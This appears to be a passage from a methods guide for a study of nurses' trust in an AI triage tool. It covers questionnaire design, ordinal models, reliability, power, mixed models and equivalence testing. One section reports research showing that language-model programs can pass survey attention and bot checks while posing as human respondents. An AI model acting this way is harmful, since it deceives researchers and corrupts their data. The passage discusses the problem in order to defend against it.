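The researchers report the three workload ratings separately under their original labels, because their average would not be a NASA-TLX score. The interpretability and accountability questions are new, so they report each one under its own wording and don't combine them into an "interpretability score" or an "accountability score".

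The accountability questions make sense only if nurses actually have to explain their decisions to someone. Before the first case, all nurses therefore learn that a senior nurse will discuss two of their decisions with them afterwards, and this discussion does take place. The optional field is the weakest of the paired measures because some people write more than others.

A different research question would justify a different split. If the hospitals cared mainly about perceived interpretability, the researchers could still keep to twelve items by using all six SIPA items, the S-TIAS, the two accountability questions and a single workload question, about mental demand.

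Hospitals that already use such a tool have another option. *Psychological assessment of AI-based decision support systems* (2023) presents a questionnaire written for this kind of tool and reports tests with 223 and then 471 people. The questionnaire covers the tool's usefulness, ease of use, comprehensibility and availability, and its effects on the supported task and on the job as a whole. Nurses who have seen only 20 written cases couldn't judge the tool's effects on their job.

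### Checking how nurses read the questions

Before the main study, the researchers interview ten other nurses. Each nurse tries the tool, reads every question aloud and says what they are thinking while choosing an answer. The interviewer then asks what the nurse took particular words to mean. One nurse may take "reliable" to mean that the software doesn't crash. Another may agree that she "understood why" because the text was easy to read, even though she couldn't explain the recommendation.

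The researchers can rewrite their own questions and test the new wording on other nurses. If nurses misread an S-TIAS item, it is better to keep its wording, clarify the instructions and report the problem.

Ten interviews are enough to find common misreadings but not rare ones. If a share p of nurses misreads a question, the chance that at least one of ten interviews reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

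This is 89% for a misreading that affects one nurse in five, and 40% for one that affects one in 20.

A few interviews after the main study are also worthwhile, especially with nurses whose answers conflict with their decisions. A nurse who gave the tool a trust score of 2 but nearly always switched to its recommendation may have misread the scale or felt that the hospital expected her to follow the tool.

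### Can the answers be averaged?

Averaging treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. An ordinal model avoids this assumption. It supposes that each person has an unobserved (latent) level of agreement on a continuous scale, and that cutpoints divide that scale into the available answers. If latent agreement is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

P(answer ≤ k) = Φ((τₖ − μ) / σ)

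where τₖ is the cutpoint between answers k and k + 1, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.

The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 100 nurses rate each version of the tool on the first interpretability question, with five possible answers:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasons | 0 | 0 | 2 | 48 | 50 | 4.48 |
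| With reasons | 4 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 60 | 4.22 |

The version without reasons has the higher mean score, and a t test, the usual test for comparing two means, gives p ≈ 0.04 for the difference. But an ordinal model in which mean latent agreement is higher with reasons predicts the same counts, after rounding. In this model, the cutpoints are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and latent agreement has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 without reasons, and a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2 with them. With reasons, the share of answers of 4 or lower is Φ((4.5 − 5) / 2) = Φ(−0.25) ≈ 40%, so 60% answer 5.

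The reversal occurs because nobody can answer higher than 5. The scale therefore doesn't capture how strongly the most convinced nurses agree, though it does capture the low answers of the unconvinced ones. Unequal steps aren't the cause, since the cutpoints here are evenly spaced. An ordinal model that assumes equal spread in both groups would miss the reversal, because under that assumption the group with the higher latent mean always has the higher expected average.

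Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) would object to both summaries. In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, they recommend first checking whether one group's answers are higher across the whole scale. Here they aren't, because the version with reasons has more answers of 5 but also more of 1, 2 and 3. No single average shows the finding that matters to the hospitals, which is that 11 nurses disagreed that they understood the version with reasons.

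Researchers disagree about how often such problems matter. Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordinal models in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. They write in the abstract, reproduced on Kruschke's blog Doing Bayesian Data Analysis (2018), that averages can cause errors including false alarms, missed effects and reversals, and that combining several items doesn't solve the problem. In an example on the blog, averages and an ordinal model lead to opposite conclusions about two films' star ratings.

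By contrast, *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) argues that ordinal models replace one doubtful assumption with another, that the latent quality is normally distributed. It considers ordinal and continuous treatment equally defensible for items with three to six answer options. The argument is about factor analysis, so it doesn't show that group averages can be safely compared.

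Choosing a rank-based test doesn't always avoid the assumption that the steps between answers are equal. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, subtracts one answer from another before ranking the differences. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 tests assumed equal steps, including 61 uses of the Wilcoxon test.

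Syiem and Velloso also reanalysed nine workload ratings from a study of learning in virtual reality. The original analysis found no differences between four ways of learning, but ordinal models found one in physical demand (p = 0.019) and one in stress (p = 0.037). This is weaker support for ordinal models than it seems, because comparing three conditions with a fourth on nine ratings takes 27 tests, and about 1.4 of them would fall below 0.05 by chance. The original analysis also tested all four conditions together, so the two analyses differed in more than how they treated the answers.

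A sensible plan for the triage study is to compare mean S-TIAS scores, because the published evidence for the scale uses means. An ordinal model of the three items can then check the result. Single questions need an ordinal model from the start. If most answers are near the top of the scale, as often happens with trust, the model should also allow the spread of answers to differ between versions.

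### What random error costs

Cronbach's alpha equals reliability only if all items reflect the construct equally strongly and their errors are unrelated. Many methodologists prefer omega, which allows items to have different loadings. For standardised items with loadings λ and unrelated errors,

ω = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)]

Three items with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 have an omega of 4.41 / (4.41 + 1.39) ≈ 0.76. Their average correlation is 0.47, which gives an alpha of 0.72.

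For items as similar as those in the S-TIAS, alpha and omega are almost identical, though reporting both takes just one extra line. Omega also needs a factor model, which is hard to estimate from a small sample and impossible to estimate for two items without further assumptions. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* questions the strong preference for such model-based measures over alpha.

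Low reliability makes differences between groups look smaller:

observed difference = true difference × √reliability

where both differences are in standard deviations. A true difference of 0.5 shrinks to 0.5 × √0.70 ≈ 0.42 at a reliability of 0.70. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d with the usual two-sided 5% threshold, a study needs about 15.7 / d² people per group.

| Reliability | Observed difference | People per group |
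|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 63 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 70 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 90 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 126 |

An exact calculation for a t test adds about one person per group, so a study with perfect measurement would need 64 people per group. The triage study has 90 nurses per version, which is about enough if reliability is 0.70.

However, a true difference of half a standard deviation is optimistic for two versions of a competent tool. If the true difference were 0.2 standard deviations, the study would need about 390 people per group with perfect measurement and 560 per group at a reliability of 0.70. Researchers should also estimate reliability among people who used the same version, because a large difference between versions can inflate alpha.

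### Several ratings from each nurse

The researchers could also track changes in trust by asking nurses to rate one statement, "I can trust this recommendation", after every case. This would produce 180 × 20 = 3,600 ratings, but they would contain less information than ratings from 3,600 independent people, because some nurses give high ratings throughout and others give low ones.

The size of the problem depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from stable differences between people. With m ratings per person,

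effective number of ratings = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

If the ICC is 0.4, the 3,600 ratings give about as much information for comparing the two groups as 3,600 / 8.6 ≈ 419 independent ratings. Ignoring this would make the standard error almost three times too small, and a chance difference could easily be taken for an effect.

A mixed model solves this by estimating a separate level for each nurse and each case:

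latent rating = effect of the version + nurse's level + case's level + error

The nurse's level accounts for nurses who are generally trusting or sceptical, and the case's level accounts for recommendations that everyone finds easy or hard to believe. The researchers can also add to the model whether the previous recommendation was wrong, if nurses find that out during the session.

People can differ widely in how they use a rating scale. In another of Syiem and Velloso's examples, 30 people rated the physical demand of exercising with a display table whose height was fixed, set by hand or adjusted automatically. On the latent scale, stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 1.37, compared with 1 for the remaining variation, so they accounted for about 65% of the variance (ICC = 1.37² / (1.37² + 1) ≈ 0.65). When everyone tries every version, as in that study, a mixed model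 can compare the ratings each person gave to the different versions, which removes most of the variation between people from the comparison.

If the researchers don't need to know how trust changed, they can average each nurse's 20 ratings and compare the 180 averages. This is simpler and avoids counting each nurse 20 times.

### One item out of eight

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, show how hard it is to interpret a difference on a single item. A concept bottleneck model first detects features that people can name, such as a bird's striped chest, and then bases its prediction on them. In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the second, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Some participants had no help, some saw only the model's prediction, some also saw the detected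 features, and some could change those features and watch the prediction update.

Everyone who had help then rated eight trust items adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' scale. Neither the average rating nor the rating of any single item differed significantly between the three kinds of help in either study (p = 0.187 and 0.076 for the averages).

Bogani and colleagues then excluded people who could have changed features but never did (31 of 87 in the first study and 30 of 86 in the second). Responses to one item, "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user", now differed between groups in both studies (p = 0.044 and 0.048). People who had changed features agreed with it less than people who had seen only the prediction. The researchers suggest that interacting with the features may have reduced trust.

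With eight independent tests and no true differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%. Bogani and colleagues multiplied each p-value by eight to correct for the eight items, but they tested each item on two versions of the sample, making 16 tests. Correcting for all 16 would raise the two p-values to about 0.09 and 0.10, although this correction is too strict because the samples overlap.

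The exclusion is a bigger problem than the number of tests because the researchers removed participants from only one group, based on their behaviour after random assignment. People who trust the model have less reason to correct its features, so removing those who made no corrections could lower the group's average trust even if interacting with the features had no effect on trust.

The repetition in the second study counts in the item's favour. If the researchers had chosen this item in advance because of the first study, they would have needed only one test in the second, with no correction for eight items. The uncorrected p-value there is about 0.007 among all participants. A new study with this item as its only planned trust comparison would be a fair test.

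Even a confirmed difference might not mean that people trusted the model too little. In the sparrow study, novices who changed features classified 86% of the birds correctly, while the model classified about 80% correctly, so lower agreement with the item was reasonable.

The non-significant differences in average trust (p = 0.187) also don't show that people trusted all versions equally. With 95 people in one group and 87 in another, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.29 standard deviations on either side of the observed difference, so the study could have missed a modest loss of trust.

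To show that two versions are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter, and conclude that the versions are equivalent if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that limit in both directions. Suppose the two triage versions differ by 0.10 points on the S-TIAS, with a standard deviation of 1.2 and 90 nurses per version:

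90% interval: 0.10 ± 1.65 × 1.2 × √(2/90) = −0.20 to 0.40

The versions are equivalent if the smallest difference that matters is 0.5 points, but the result is inconclusive if it is 0.3 points. Researchers who haven't set a limit can still report the interval so readers can apply their own.

### When the respondent may be a program

Recruiting 180 nurses through an online panel is quicker than visiting hospitals, but some of the answers may come from software. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that uses a language model to complete surveys. It gave coherent, plausible answers and passed almost all of the usual quality checks, including logic puzzles and questions designed to detect machines. Language models have become more capable since then, so passing an attention check is no longer good evidence that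 a respondent is human.

Such answers could do particular damage to a trust study because they can make the data look better by raising alpha, even as they reduce the measured difference between groups. If a tenth of the respondents in each group are programs that answer the same way whichever version they see, a true difference of 0.50 points is measured as 0.45.

Researchers dispute how often this happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who get help from a language model, programs that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and programs that maintain their own accounts on a survey panel. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and object that the code isn't public. Panels such as Prolific also track accounts over time and check devices, and testing survey questions in isolation doesn't capture this. One of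 these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on an analysis whose conclusion was "not yet", though two of its authors also work for Prolific. Human fraud is an older problem. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes online groups where people trade survey accounts and advice on getting into paid studies.

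Westwood's result and the critics' objections can both be right. A program can pass the checks inside a survey, but that doesn't show how many programs get onto a well-run panel. Researchers therefore have good reason to verify who is answering instead of relying on trick questions.

The researchers running the triage study can recruit through the hospitals, check nurses' professional registration and hold the session in person or on a supervised video call. If they have to use a panel, they should choose one that verifies identities and tracks accounts over time, and report which checks it carried out. Bogani and colleagues excluded people who left the browser tab more than three times. This rule may catch someone who copies questions into a chatbot, but not a program that operates the browser.

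### What to report

- **Wording:** every question and instruction exactly as participants saw it, including the name used for the tool.
- **Answers:** the number of options, their labels, and how many people in each group chose each one.
- **Changes:** every item that the researchers dropped, added or reworded, with the reason and the original source.
- **Scoring:** which answers they reversed, how they combined items, and what they did with missing answers.
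- **Reliability:** alpha or omega for each composite score in this sample, with a confidence interval.
- **Participants:** how the researchers recruited and verified them, and how many they excluded from each group and why.
- **Comparisons:** the result and confidence interval for every planned comparison, including those that found nothing, with unplanned comparisons listed separately.
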